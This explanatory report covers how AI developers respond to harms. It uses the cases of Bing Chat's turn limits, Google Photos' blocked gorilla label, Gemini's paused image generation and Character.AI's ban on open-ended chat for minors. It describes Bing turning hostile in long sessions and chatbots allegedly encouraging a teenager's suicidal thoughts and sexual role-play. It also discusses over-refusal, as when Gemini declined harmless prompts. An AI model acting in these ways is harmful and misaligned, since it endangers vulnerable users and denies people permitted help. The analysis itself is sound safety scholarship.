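# How AI developers respond to discovered harms by restricting systems or retraining them

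## What a developer can change when a system causes harm

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often discover a system's harms only after the public has begun to use it. A chatbot may become hostile, an image generator may produce degrading pictures of real people, or a program may delete a company's database. The developer can then restrict the system by withdrawing a feature, shutting out a group of users, narrowing what the software may do, or taking it offline. The developer can also train the system further so that it behaves better without losing abilities or users. Many developers do both, and they tend to restrict the system first because a restriction can take effect the same day.

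What a developer can change, and how quickly, depends on how the system is built. A chatbot or an image generator has several layers between its original training and the screen, although it looks like one program to its user.

### From training to the screen

The core of an AI system is the model, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that turns an input, such as a typed request, into an output, such as a paragraph or a picture. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples, rather than writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes development as a sequence of stages, and this sequence applies to image generators as well as chatbots.

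Developers start by collecting and cleaning data, and they can leave out harmful material, including examples that contain dangerous knowledge. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer with a faulty product on the market has good reason to fix it at a later stage rather than repeat pretraining.

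Pretraining produces a base model that has broad knowledge but may ignore instructions or produce harmful material. The usual remedy is retraining, which here means any further training meant to change a model's behavior, before or after release. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the responses they want and adjust the model's weights until it imitates them. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's responses gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of responses more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the scores on people's preferences between responses.

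Most refusals come from retraining. Developers add examples of the model declining requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, to the training data, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Too much of this training causes over-refusal, where the model rejects harmless requests, often legitimate medical questions, because they resemble harmful ones. Retraining needs far less computing power than pretraining but a good deal of human labor. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

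A model is only one part of an AI product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. One component is the system instructions, text that the developer sends to the model along with each user's message to set out the model's role and what it should avoid. The developer can rewrite these instructions without retraining the model. Another component is the filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them.

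A developer can build a filter by prompting a general language model to judge whether a text is harmful. The Frontier Model Forum considers this relatively simple to set up, though every check adds cost and delay. A classifier trained for the purpose takes longer to develop but usually runs faster, and it can stop a response while the model is still producing it. Someone has to decide how strict either filter should be, and a stricter setting catches more harmful material but also blocks more that is harmless. A blocked answer and a refusal can look identical to a user, although only the refusal comes from the model, so outsiders often struggle to tell whether a company has changed the filter or the model.

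A developer can also change the product built around the model and its filters, including how long a conversation can run, whether users can upload photographs, and which tools the software can operate. Tools matter most for an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by using a browser, a code runner or a database. An agent's permissions are what it is technically able to reach or change, regardless of its instructions.

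The outermost layer is the account rules, which set who may use the product and for what. A developer may limit access to, for instance, vetted organizations or paying subscribers. It may also want to treat minors differently, which requires age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, such as asking for a birthdate, estimating age from behavior, or checking identity. Age assurance only sorts users by age so that other rules can apply, and those rules don't protect children it fails to identify. A child can easily enter a false birthdate. An identity check is harder to fool, but it requires adults to prove who they are as well.

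*The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of the safeguards on its AI search engine, describes most of these layers in a single product. Bing used OpenAI's GPT-4, to which Microsoft added system instructions (a "metaprompt") and classifiers that checked search queries, chat messages and generated answers. When a classifier flagged something, Bing could withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. Users had to sign in with a Microsoft account, and a waitlist limited their numbers during the preview. Microsoft was changing the product daily, which any developer can do if it can edit instructions, filters and settings without changing the model.

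### Two kinds of response

Capability restriction here means limiting what a system can do, who can use it or where it runs, without relying on the model to behave differently. Behavioral alignment means training a model to act as intended while keeping its abilities and its users. If a company removes the button for uploading photographs and closes the connection behind it, users can't bring the feature back by rewording their prompts. If it instead trains the model to decline certain edits, the ability is still in the weights, and the protection lasts only as long as the model keeps declining.

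*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five classes of restriction that a developer can apply to a model already in use, based on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. The paper, written by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, addresses catastrophic risks, but the same measures can be used for lesser harms.

| Class | What the developer decides | Measures in the class |
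|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Who may use the model | Blocking individuals or groups; keeping access only for an approved list |
| Access frequency limits | How much use is possible | Caps on prompts per hour, on calls to other software, on the number of users or applications |
| Capability or feature restrictions | What the model or product can do | Shorter memory within a conversation; session resets; output filters; limits on autonomy; removal of dangerous capabilities |
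| Use case restrictions | Which purposes are open | Bans on high-stakes applications; narrower, single-purpose versions; limits on tools |
| Shutdown | Whether the model runs at all | Removal from the market; cutting the power; destroying the model; no return before an independent review |

These measures all had precedents by 2023. O'Brien and colleagues mention that OpenAI had blocked users in Italy, a user-based restriction applied to a whole country. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. A developer can also combine classes of restriction, for example by giving outside auditors full access to a model while everyone else gets a version with fewer functions. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on the same taxonomy, describes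 the measures as a spectrum. The scheme depends on the developer controlling access, so most of these restrictions become unenforceable once anyone can download a model's weights.

The removal of dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing pathogens, fits less well in the table than the other entries. O'Brien and colleagues class it as a capability restriction and include fine-tuning and RLHF among the methods. In a footnote, they acknowledge that RLHF does not directly remove a capability but steers the model away from dangerous outputs. They would still include it to the extent that the ability is effectively gone for users. That is reasonable during an incident, when a developer mainly needs the dangerous outputs to stop. It is less useful for comparing responses, because the category then covers both models that lack a capability and models that still have it but are trained to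 refuse.

The Frontier Model Forum classes refusal training as behavioral alignment and treats "capability limitation" as a separate category. Capability limitation covers attempts to keep a model from having the knowledge in the first place, either by filtering the training data or by "unlearning", which tries to erase specific knowledge from a finished model. The Forum warns that unlearning may be reversible with modest effort, so the distinction depends on how well the erasure works. Developers do not always make this distinction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's list of potential safeguards, which places training a model to refuse beside unlearning.

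The distinction here between capability restriction and behavioral alignment depends on how a change works. Training a model to refuse is behavioral alignment, even when the developer says it has removed an ability. Using training to erase knowledge is a restriction, but only to the extent that the knowledge stays gone. A filter is also a restriction, and although it may itself be a trained model, it doesn't change the model behind it. Capability restriction is therefore considerably broader than the Forum's capability limitation, because it also includes filters and access controls.

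New system instructions and rollbacks are neither restrictions nor retraining. New instructions involve no training, but they work only if the model follows them. A rollback replaces a deployed model with an earlier version, which also involves no new training and helps only if the earlier version behaved better. It seems clearest to call each of these measures by its own name.

In practice, developers combine these measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering some of the holes in the one before. Timing is another reason to combine them. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from remediation, which repairs the cause. If someone is using a model to design a pathogen, disabling the account may contain the problem at once. If the design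 is already circulating, that containment has failed, but the developer can still prevent a repeat by limiting access to a short list of approved users. Remediation, which might then mean retraining the model, "may require changes to the model and take time", and the developer has to test that the repair works and has not caused new faults.

On this account, a restriction is a temporary measure until a repair is ready. The repair may never follow, and the restriction itself may come late, because developers have financial and reputational reasons to avoid imposing one.

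### Bing Chat's turn limits

An early, small-scale example is the AI version of Bing, which Microsoft opened to a wider audience on February 7, 2023. Within days the chatbot was behaving very strangely (Willison, 2023, *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*). *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) described a bot that became emotional when it worked for too long.

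A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replying in a tone nobody had designed. The company suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to reflect the user's tone. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for web services, told Willison that when users wrote rude or strange statements for many turns, the model would lose track of who had said what and begin predicting the user's next line instead of replying to the last one.

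Microsoft later explained that its internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate conversations. But Willison pointed out that a user had already posted a very similar exchange in a public support thread on November 23, 2022, during a quiet trial in India and probably other countries. He guessed that nobody on the relevant teams had seen it.

On February 17, 2023, Microsoft limited Bing chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). A turn was one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. In its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge* update on chat, Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Around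 the same time, Microsoft added filters that ended a conversation when a user drew Bing into talking about its opinions or feelings.

These changes belong to the product and filter layers, and presumably left the model itself as easy to confuse as before. In the taxonomy's terms, the daily cap is an access frequency limit, and the five-turn cap, with its reset, is a capability restriction. The five-turn cap had most of the effect because a model that starts afresh after five turns never reaches the fifteenth, whereas a daily cap alone would have allowed a single conversation of 50 turns.

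Users soon asked for longer chats. On February 21, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, which Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* described as very slow progress. By February 24 the daily limit was 100, and that day Parakhin also announced a fix for the model's confusion over who had said what. gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023) explained that Microsoft had begun tagging the different parts of the model's input so that the model could distinguish a user's words from search results and its own earlier replies. Parakhin said the tags were needed for a new set of system instructions, "Prompt v96", which was in turn needed for longer conversations.

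Microsoft then raised the limits in steps. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reported an increase from 10 per session and 120 per day. Okemwa (2023), in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, reported that the limits reached 30 per session and 300 per day on June 1. Thirty turns is twice the length at which Microsoft had first seen trouble, so by June the cap can no longer have been the main thing preventing hostile replies. The tags, the new instructions and the filters are the most likely explanation. Retraining may also have helped, since Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* post on the first increase mentions "improvements in the model" without saying what they were. On the public record, the restriction gave Microsoft about two weeks at full or nearly full strength, and the best-documented fix was a change to what the model received as input,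 which is neither a restriction nor retraining.

### What to ask of each case

Few later cases are so tidy, but the same questions can be put to all of them.

- Where did the harm arise? The source may be the model's training, its instructions, the design of the product, or people who set out to misuse it, and a change at one layer may leave a fault at another untouched.
- Did the developer try retraining, and was that before the restriction, after it or not at all? Companies announce a withdrawn feature more readily than they describe a training run, so sometimes nobody outside the company knows.
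- What exactly did the developer restrict, and for whom?
- Did the restriction hold, or did users find a way around it?
- Did the developer ever lift it, and if so, what had changed in the meantime?

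## Google Photos and Gemini: a label removed for years and a feature paused for months

Google has twice restricted a product because of how it handled pictures of people. In 2015 Google Photos, a service that stores and sorts users' pictures, labeled Black people as gorillas. Google stopped it from using that label, which was still missing eight years later. In 2024 the company's chatbot, Gemini, drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex, and Google stopped it from generating any images of people. Paying users began to get the feature back about six months later.

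### The gorilla label

Google released Photos as a stand-alone app in May 2015. It offered unlimited storage for pictures under a certain resolution, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020). An image classifier, a model that assigns labels to pictures, automatically grouped each user's photos by the people, places and objects in them.

On June 28 Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in New York, saw that Google Photos had recognized his brother's graduation but had labeled a series of photos of Alciné and a friend at a concert "gorilla". He complained to Google on Twitter, and the company dealt with the label within 14 hours, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015).

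Google's software had made similar mistakes before. ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reports that, according to Google's chief social architect, Yonatan Zunger, it had labeled people of all races as dogs. The gorilla label was far worse because of its history. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), a study of the image datasets used to train AI, traces the comparison of Black people to apes to the thirteenth century and describes how it was used to justify slavery and colonialism.

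Google apologized and said it would no longer apply the label to groups of photos. It also promised longer-term work on which words to be careful about in photos of people and on how well the software recognized dark-skinned faces. At the time, Techlicious described the gorilla category as temporarily disabled.

Google blamed the error on having too few photos of Black people in its training data, so the obvious longer-term remedy would have been to add more and retrain the classifier. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC that this was a large job because a machine would need thousands or millions of examples to catch all the different types of error. He said a company that used such a system had to accept that some mistakes would remain.

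### What journalists found in 2018 and 2023

In 2018 the magazine Wired tested Google Photos on a library with many animal pictures. The app was good at finding most species, but it returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", as Đuđić Kalinin wrote in *There, I fixed it*. Google confirmed to Wired that it had blocked "gorilla" in 2015 and extended the block to the other three words more recently. According to Techdirt, Google said the words would stay blocked until it had solved the problem, but gave no date.

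The New York Times ran a similar test with 44 images in 2023, as summarized in PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). The app found cats and kangaroos but no primates, although some of the photos showed them.

| Search word | 2018 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chimpanzee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon | Results | Nothing |
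| Orangutan | Results | Nothing |
| Gibbon, marmoset | Results | Not reported |

The 2023 collection was small and may not have included a baboon or an orangutan. But a Google spokesman said the company had prevented the app from labeling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". The block had therefore probably widened again. Apple's photo app had the same gap. It returned a result for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in a picture, such as on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

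The 2018 results also suggest how the block worked. Trusted Reviews' *Google's fix for its 'racist' Photos app couldn't be clunkier* noted that Wired could find some kinds of monkey as long as their names did not end in "monkey". Since searches still found marmosets, most likely the classifier could still recognize primates and Google had removed certain words from the product, which would make the block a kind of filter.

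Wired also found that searching Google Photos for "African American" returned only a picture of a grazing antelope, while "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs of people. Searches for "Afro" and "African" did find Black people. Đuđić Kalinin interpreted these results as a further restriction on racial categories, but poor recognition could also explain them. If Google imposed the restriction deliberately, the people it meant to protect also lost a way to search their own photos.

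There is little evidence from after 2023 on whether the block remains. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated page, states that it was still there "nearly a decade later" but describes no test. Google has since added Ask Photos, a Gemini search tool that takes questions in ordinary language. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reported complaints that it has trouble finding a picture of a monkey at the zoo. Users also complain about its other searches, so the trouble with monkeys could equally be due to poor search or to a block.

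Google Photos still seems to block some words. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* described a user who got no results for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints" in Ask Photos or, by the user's account, in the older search. Searching for "hemp" brought up the same pictures. Wired found a similar weakness in 2018, when "monkey" failed but "marmoset" worked. The 2026 article doesn't establish whether "gorilla" is still blocked.

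### How tuning produced Gemini's false images

Gemini's images of people went wrong because Google was trying to keep it from reproducing biases common in image datasets. Researchers had found that many large datasets contain mostly white people, or show most doctors as men, and a generator trained on such data tends to repeat the pattern.

Google added image generation to Gemini in early February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. About three weeks later, users began posting plainly false pictures that Gemini had made. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* lists Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. Requests for images of white people often failed, and Elon Musk and others accused the company of bias against white people. On February 22, a day after the posts began to spread widely, Google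 announced that it would pause images of people and "re-release an improved version soon", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, he wrote, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. It had also tuned Gemini to show a range of people, which makes sense for a request such as "someone walking a dog" that doesn't specify the person's appearance. But the tuning failed to make exceptions for requests that specify it, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for historical settings that may determine it, so Gemini varied people's appearance in those cases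 too.

Raghavan said the second fault was that, over time, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. This over-refusal may explain why Gemini turned down requests for images of white people, since Raghavan said Google had not wanted it to refuse images of any group.

Both of Gemini's faults came from Google's attempts to improve the model's behavior. Without the tuning for variety, a request for the Founding Fathers would probably have produced white men, as in most existing pictures of them. By contrast, Google blamed the Google Photos fault on gaps in the original training data.

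It is less clear what "tuning" involved. An NPR report published by Michigan Public calls it fine-tuning, which would make it retraining. Raghavan does not specify the method, and new system instructions could also have produced more varied pictures. Either way, Google had tried to change how Gemini behaved instead of limiting what it could do.

Google turned off all images of people, a crude measure that reliably stopped the false portraits. Blocking a few words would not have worked, because the fault could appear in any request that specified who was in the picture. Banning "Founding Fathers", for example, would not have affected images of popes or German soldiers. Google took a lighter approach to Gemini's written answers, which were also drawing complaints. When a user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini replied that it was difficult to say. By the time of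 NPR's report, that answer had changed without Google withdrawing the chatbot.

### How images of people came back

On February 27, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable". He promised better launch processes, more thorough evaluations and more red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. He expected to relaunch the feature within weeks, but the relaunch took about six months.

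In August 2024 Google announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3. Everyone could use Imagen 3 for other pictures, but generating images of people was at first limited to an early access version, in English, for Gemini Advanced subscribers and business customers. According to 9to5Google, Google said it had made technical improvements and worked on its evaluation sets, red-teaming and product principles.

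When the feature returned, Google barred it from generating photorealistic images of identifiable people, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* contrasted the rule on identifiable people with the deepfakes coming from Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI. These exclusions did not address the historical inaccuracies that had led to the pause. Google was relying on the new model and the new tests to prevent those.

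Free users waited longer than subscribers to generate images of people. In October 2024 the feature still required a subscription, which cost $19.99 a month after a free trial, as PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) reported. 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* described the later rollout to free users, starting with English-language users in the United States. The technology writer Tess Ryan dates that rollout to February 2025, so the pause lasted about a year for free users.

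Google released the feature in stages, which meant a smaller group of users could expose remaining faults before it reached everyone. Google may also have wanted to charge for it, and the staged release doesn't show which motive mattered more.

Since then Google has extended the feature to more people and connected it to their personal data. In November 2025 it added Nano Banana, Gemini's image editing model, to Google Photos (Marzan, 2025, *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos*). A month later it opened image generation in the Gemini app to users of all ages with accounts on Workspace, its service for schools and businesses, according to Google's *Users of all ages can now generate images in the Gemini app* (2025). Those under 18 can refine a generated image with follow-up requests but have fewer ways to edit it. In April 2026 Google gave subscribers image generation that draws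 on their Gmail, Google Photos and other data, and it later made this free to users in the United States aged 13 or over, according to The Next Web's *Google makes Gemini's personalized image generation free for all US users*.

By 2026, Gemini was generating images of people for both free users and subscribers, and the remaining age limits were fairly light. The 2024 rule against images of identifiable people can hardly apply unchanged to a tool that edits users' own photos, many of which show family and friends. How far Google still applies the rule to strangers and public figures is less clear.

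### Why only one restriction ended

Google presented both restrictions as temporary. It tied the Gemini pause to the release of an improved version of the feature, which it then delivered. For Google Photos, it promised better recognition of dark-skinned faces and was still promising a fix in 2018, but it never brought the label back. By 2023 the block had become a substitute for a repair. Google's spokesman defended it by weighing benefit against harm, an argument that would hold even if Google never fixed the problem.

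Google may have improved the classifier since blocking the label, but outsiders can't tell from the app because the block hides correct "gorilla" labels as well as offensive ones. When Gemini's paused feature returned, users could try the old prompts again. But Google had changed the model, the tests and the rules before the relaunch, so it's impossible to tell how much of any improvement came from retraining.

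How much each restriction reduced the product's usefulness probably mattered too. Few people need to search their photos for gorillas, and those who do can find them by scrolling. Many users want a chatbot that can generate images of people, and ChatGPT was already offering image generation. Google therefore had a strong commercial reason to finish the repair in Gemini, but very little reason to do so in Photos.

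### The case for a lasting block

The best defense of the label block is that average accuracy doesn't reflect how much harm rare errors can do. Google Photos has more than 1.5 billion monthly users and holds trillions of files, by Shah's account. If the app made this error only once in every billion photos, it would still make it about 1,000 times in every trillion. Each error could deeply insult the person in the picture, while the label only makes it slightly quicker to find a zoo photo. A block can therefore be the right choice even for a very good classifier, and Bengio's warning that some mistakes will always remain supports this argument.

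The block can be defended even if AI has improved, because general progress doesn't guarantee progress on this error. Critics of the block often argue from general progress, as PetaPixel did when it pointed to "huge advances" in AI since 2015. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* found that dehumanizing associations with Black people became worse as datasets and models grew. The study did not test Google's classifier, but it is a good reason not to assume that a newer model is safe.

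Google could measure the error directly, for example with the method in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024). The researchers ran videos of people through several models and compared the labels across age, gender and apparent skin tone. They counted a prediction as harmful if at least three of the model's five most likely labels were on a list that included "gorilla". A photo app would need a stricter standard, because one such label was enough to cause the harm in 2015.

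A stronger objection is that the block protects people only in the product where Google installed it. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril tested Google Vision, a separate image-labeling service, on cartoon characters. Darkening a character's skin was enough in most cases to make the service label the character an animal instead of a human. A Google director called the result unacceptable and said that several teams were investigating. The test used cartoons rather than photographs, and Kayser-Bril noted that nobody could identify the cause without an independent audit. Still, Kayser-Bril found a closely related error in another Google product years after Google blocked the word in Photos. The Markup likewise described the block as a patch over the problem.

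A developer can also restrict a label without removing it. In 2020 Google Vision labeled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun", but labeled the same hand "tool" after testers lightened the skin. Google kept the "gun" label but now shows it only when the software is highly certain. Requiring high certainty for the "gorilla" label would let Google Photos find some gorillas again, but it would not prevent errors that the classifier makes confidently. Google could also hide the label whenever the software detects a person, but this would be least reliable for photos of Black people, because the original fault was that the software failed to recognize them as people.

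Google's decision to keep the block seems reasonable because users lose so little. Its failure to show whether it ever repaired the classifier is harder to defend, because it could test the classifier privately and publish the error rates without restoring the label.

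## Character.AI: from content controls for teenagers to a ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI is a service where people hold long conversations with invented characters. Unlike Google's restrictions, which applied to every user, its main restriction applied to one age group. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats, its main product, after several families had sued it over chatbots that they said had pushed their children toward self-harm or suicide. For about a year before that, it had tried to make the chats safe enough for teenagers.

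Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021 and released its service in September 2022. At Google, they had worked on LaMDA, a conversational model that the company decided not to release because of safety concerns. Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against Character.AI and both founders, quotes Shazeer's explanation in a 2023 interview that large companies "have concerns around launching products that can say anything".

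Users can write a character's personality or pick a character that somebody else has published. The characters include cartoon figures, celebrities and self-described therapists, and some users treat them as friends or romantic partners. By October 2025 the service had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10% of whom said they were under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*.

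### The Garcia lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to his sexual and romantic relationship with one of Character.AI's characters, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported her claims that the company was responsible for his death and knew or "should have known" that its product would harm minors. Her suit also named Google and Character.AI's two founders. Google had licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders that year.

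In May 2025 Anne Conway, the federal judge in the case, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The company had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit, but Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. She also allowed Garcia to sue over Character.AI as a defective product, but only for faults in the app itself, not for the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

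Character.AI settled the case before trial in January 2026, along with similar suits from other families. Harrison Dupré's *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (2026) describes the sum as undisclosed. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death or which part of the product was at fault.

### A separate model for teenagers

In December 2024, less than two months after Garcia sued, the plaintiffs in a second case asked a judge to shut the platform down until Character.AI had dealt with the alleged dangers, CBS News reported. On December 12 the company announced changes for users under 18.

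The main change was a separate language model for teenagers. In a post quoted by RetailWire, the company said the goal was to "guide the model away from certain responses or interactions" so that teenagers would see less sensitive or suggestive content. Character.AI didn't explain how it had made the new model. The model differs from the adult version mainly in how it responds, so it is probably a product of retraining, which would make the change an attempt at behavioral alignment.

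The other changes were mostly restrictions. BOOM's *Character.AI Rolls Out Teen-Focused Safety Features Following Lawsuit Allegations* describes stricter blocking of suggestive replies, a check that would detect and block inappropriate prompts, and a referral to a suicide prevention line when a conversation mentioned suicide or self-harm. Minors could also no longer edit a character's replies. Editing mattered because a language model bases each reply on the text already in the conversation. If a user rewrites a character's last reply to make it sexual, the next reply is more likely to be sexual too, regardless of how the model was trained.

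These measures applied only to users the company knew to be minors. Users had to be at least 13, and they reported their own ages. The site had tools to stop someone who failed the age check from trying again, but a child who gave an adult's birthdate the first time would get the adult model.

There is little public evidence on how well the teen controls worked, and most of it is unfavorable. In April 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, rated Character.AI an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers. Coleman relies on that assessment for his claims that characters made sexual advances and encouraged or trivialized self-harm, drug use and violence. Such replies could have come from a weak teen model or reached teenagers using adult accounts. The first problem calls for better training and the second for better age assurance, but Character.AI seems never to have published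 figures that would distinguish between them.

Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, told The Verge that the number of users under 18 had shrunk after the company began changing their experience earlier that year. In the interview, which techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban* republished, he said they had gone to "other platforms, which are not as safe". This movement of excluded or dissatisfied users to another product is called displacement. He had an interest in calling rival products less safe, and he gave no data for the comparison. The drop could also include teenagers who had started claiming to be adults. Still, Anand expected some displacement before he imposed a much stricter limit.

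### The end of open-ended chat

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, the company would cap their chat time at two hours a day and lower the cap over the following weeks, according to a statement it gave to Fortune (2025).

The initial two-hour limit was loose. The company said that use across all its daily users averaged 70 to 80 minutes, so the limit would have affected only people who chatted far more than most. Those users were presumably also the most attached to their characters, and lowering the limit gradually gave them about four weeks to adjust.

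In O'Brien and colleagues' taxonomy, the ban is both a user-based restriction and a feature restriction. Minors kept their accounts and could still make videos and stories with the characters. But Anand acknowledged to The Verge that people spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on those features than on chat. The ban therefore removed most teenagers' reason for using the service.

Character.AI could not enforce such a rule with birthdates alone, so it announced a new form of age assurance at the same time. It worked in three steps:

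1. An in-house model estimated each user's age from the kinds of characters the user chose, combined with other data from the site and from third parties. It covered new and existing accounts, according to Briefly's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*.
2. If the model judged that a user was under 18, the service moved that user to the restricted version immediately.
3. An adult whom the model had misjudged could get full access back by proving their age through Persona, an outside verification company. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the process relied on selfies and government identity documents.

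This design spares most adults an identity check, since only users whom the model flags have to prove their age. But the model can miss minors, such as a 15-year-old whose taste in characters resembles an adult's, and it can flag adults who like cartoon characters. Anand said in October that the company could not know the "real numbers" of minors on the service until it began using the age model.

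### What the company gave as its reason

In its announcement, Character.AI cited news reports and regulators' questions, some about the content teenagers might encounter and others about how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". The second concern would justify a ban on its own, because if long, unscripted conversation with an artificial companion is bad for a 14-year-old regardless of what the companion writes, neither retraining nor a filter can fix it.

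The families and the states alleged instead that the replies themselves were harmful. In the states' summary of the Garcia suit, a chatbot cultivated a sexually exploitative relationship with a boy and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Coleman lists sexual role-play, encouragement of self-harm, and mental health advice from characters posing as psychologists and doctors, and he claims the service lacked adequate content filtering. If these allegations are right, the content controls were far from perfect, and the company chose to discuss a hypothetical failure while being sued over actual ones. Futurism's *Scratch That* pointed out that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits and cited no internal safety research.

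The company may have chosen this wording to avoid admitting fault in the teen model, but it was still legally risky. Conway had allowed product claims over the app's design but not over the ideas in its conversations, so a statement that open-ended chat might itself be unsuitable for teenagers came close to what a plaintiff would want to prove.

The two accounts also overlap. The plaintiffs complained about emotional dependence as well as explicit content, and Coleman argues that the product exploits children's difficulty in telling real friends from artificial ones. Dependence develops over many messages. A filter that checks one message at a time would rightly allow a character to say it has missed the user, but hundreds of such messages over several months may lead a lonely teenager to withdraw from other people. For that kind of harm, the company's reason is a good one, even if filters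 caught every explicit reply.

In principle, a developer could also address dependence by retraining characters to say plainly that they are software, end conversations that have gone on too long, or encourage users to see friends. It is unclear whether Character.AI tried this with teenagers. It would have been awkward for the company, since people came to the service for characters that stayed in character, and its marketing had promised that they were "good at pretending to be real". The developer of a general assistant has less to lose from such retraining. OpenAI, for instance, retrained ChatGPT to respond differently to distress and kept separate rules for its teenage users.

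Anand also told The New York Times that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment", and he referred to OpenAI's acknowledgement that long conversations can become unpredictable. A turn limit like Bing's would have been less drastic than a ban, but it would have made the characters poor companions, because a relationship with a character depends on continuing earlier conversations.

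This evidence does not rule out that retraining could have made the service safe for teenagers. The teen model had been in use for less than 11 months when the company announced the ban, and lawsuits and regulators' inquiries had accumulated during that time. A company in that position might withdraw a product it believed it could eventually repair, because it could not risk another death while it tried.

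### Stories and the loss of a companion

On the day the ban took full effect, Character.AI introduced Stories, in which users pick characters and a genre and make choices as the plot unfolds, as in a choose-your-own-adventure book. The company called it a guided way to explore fiction "in lieu of open-ended chat", according to *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*. It also said that Stories would not reuse sensitive content from old chats, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025).

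Stories follows directly from the reason the company gave. A structured plot removes the danger if it lies in unscripted conversation, but does much less if it lies in what the model writes. Coleman's suit, filed six weeks after the launch, alleges that minors could use Stories to set up scenes between characters that depicted explicit and romantic relationships and violence. The company may have tightened the feature since, but the allegation illustrates why a developer that restricts the form of a product still needs the model inside it to behave well.

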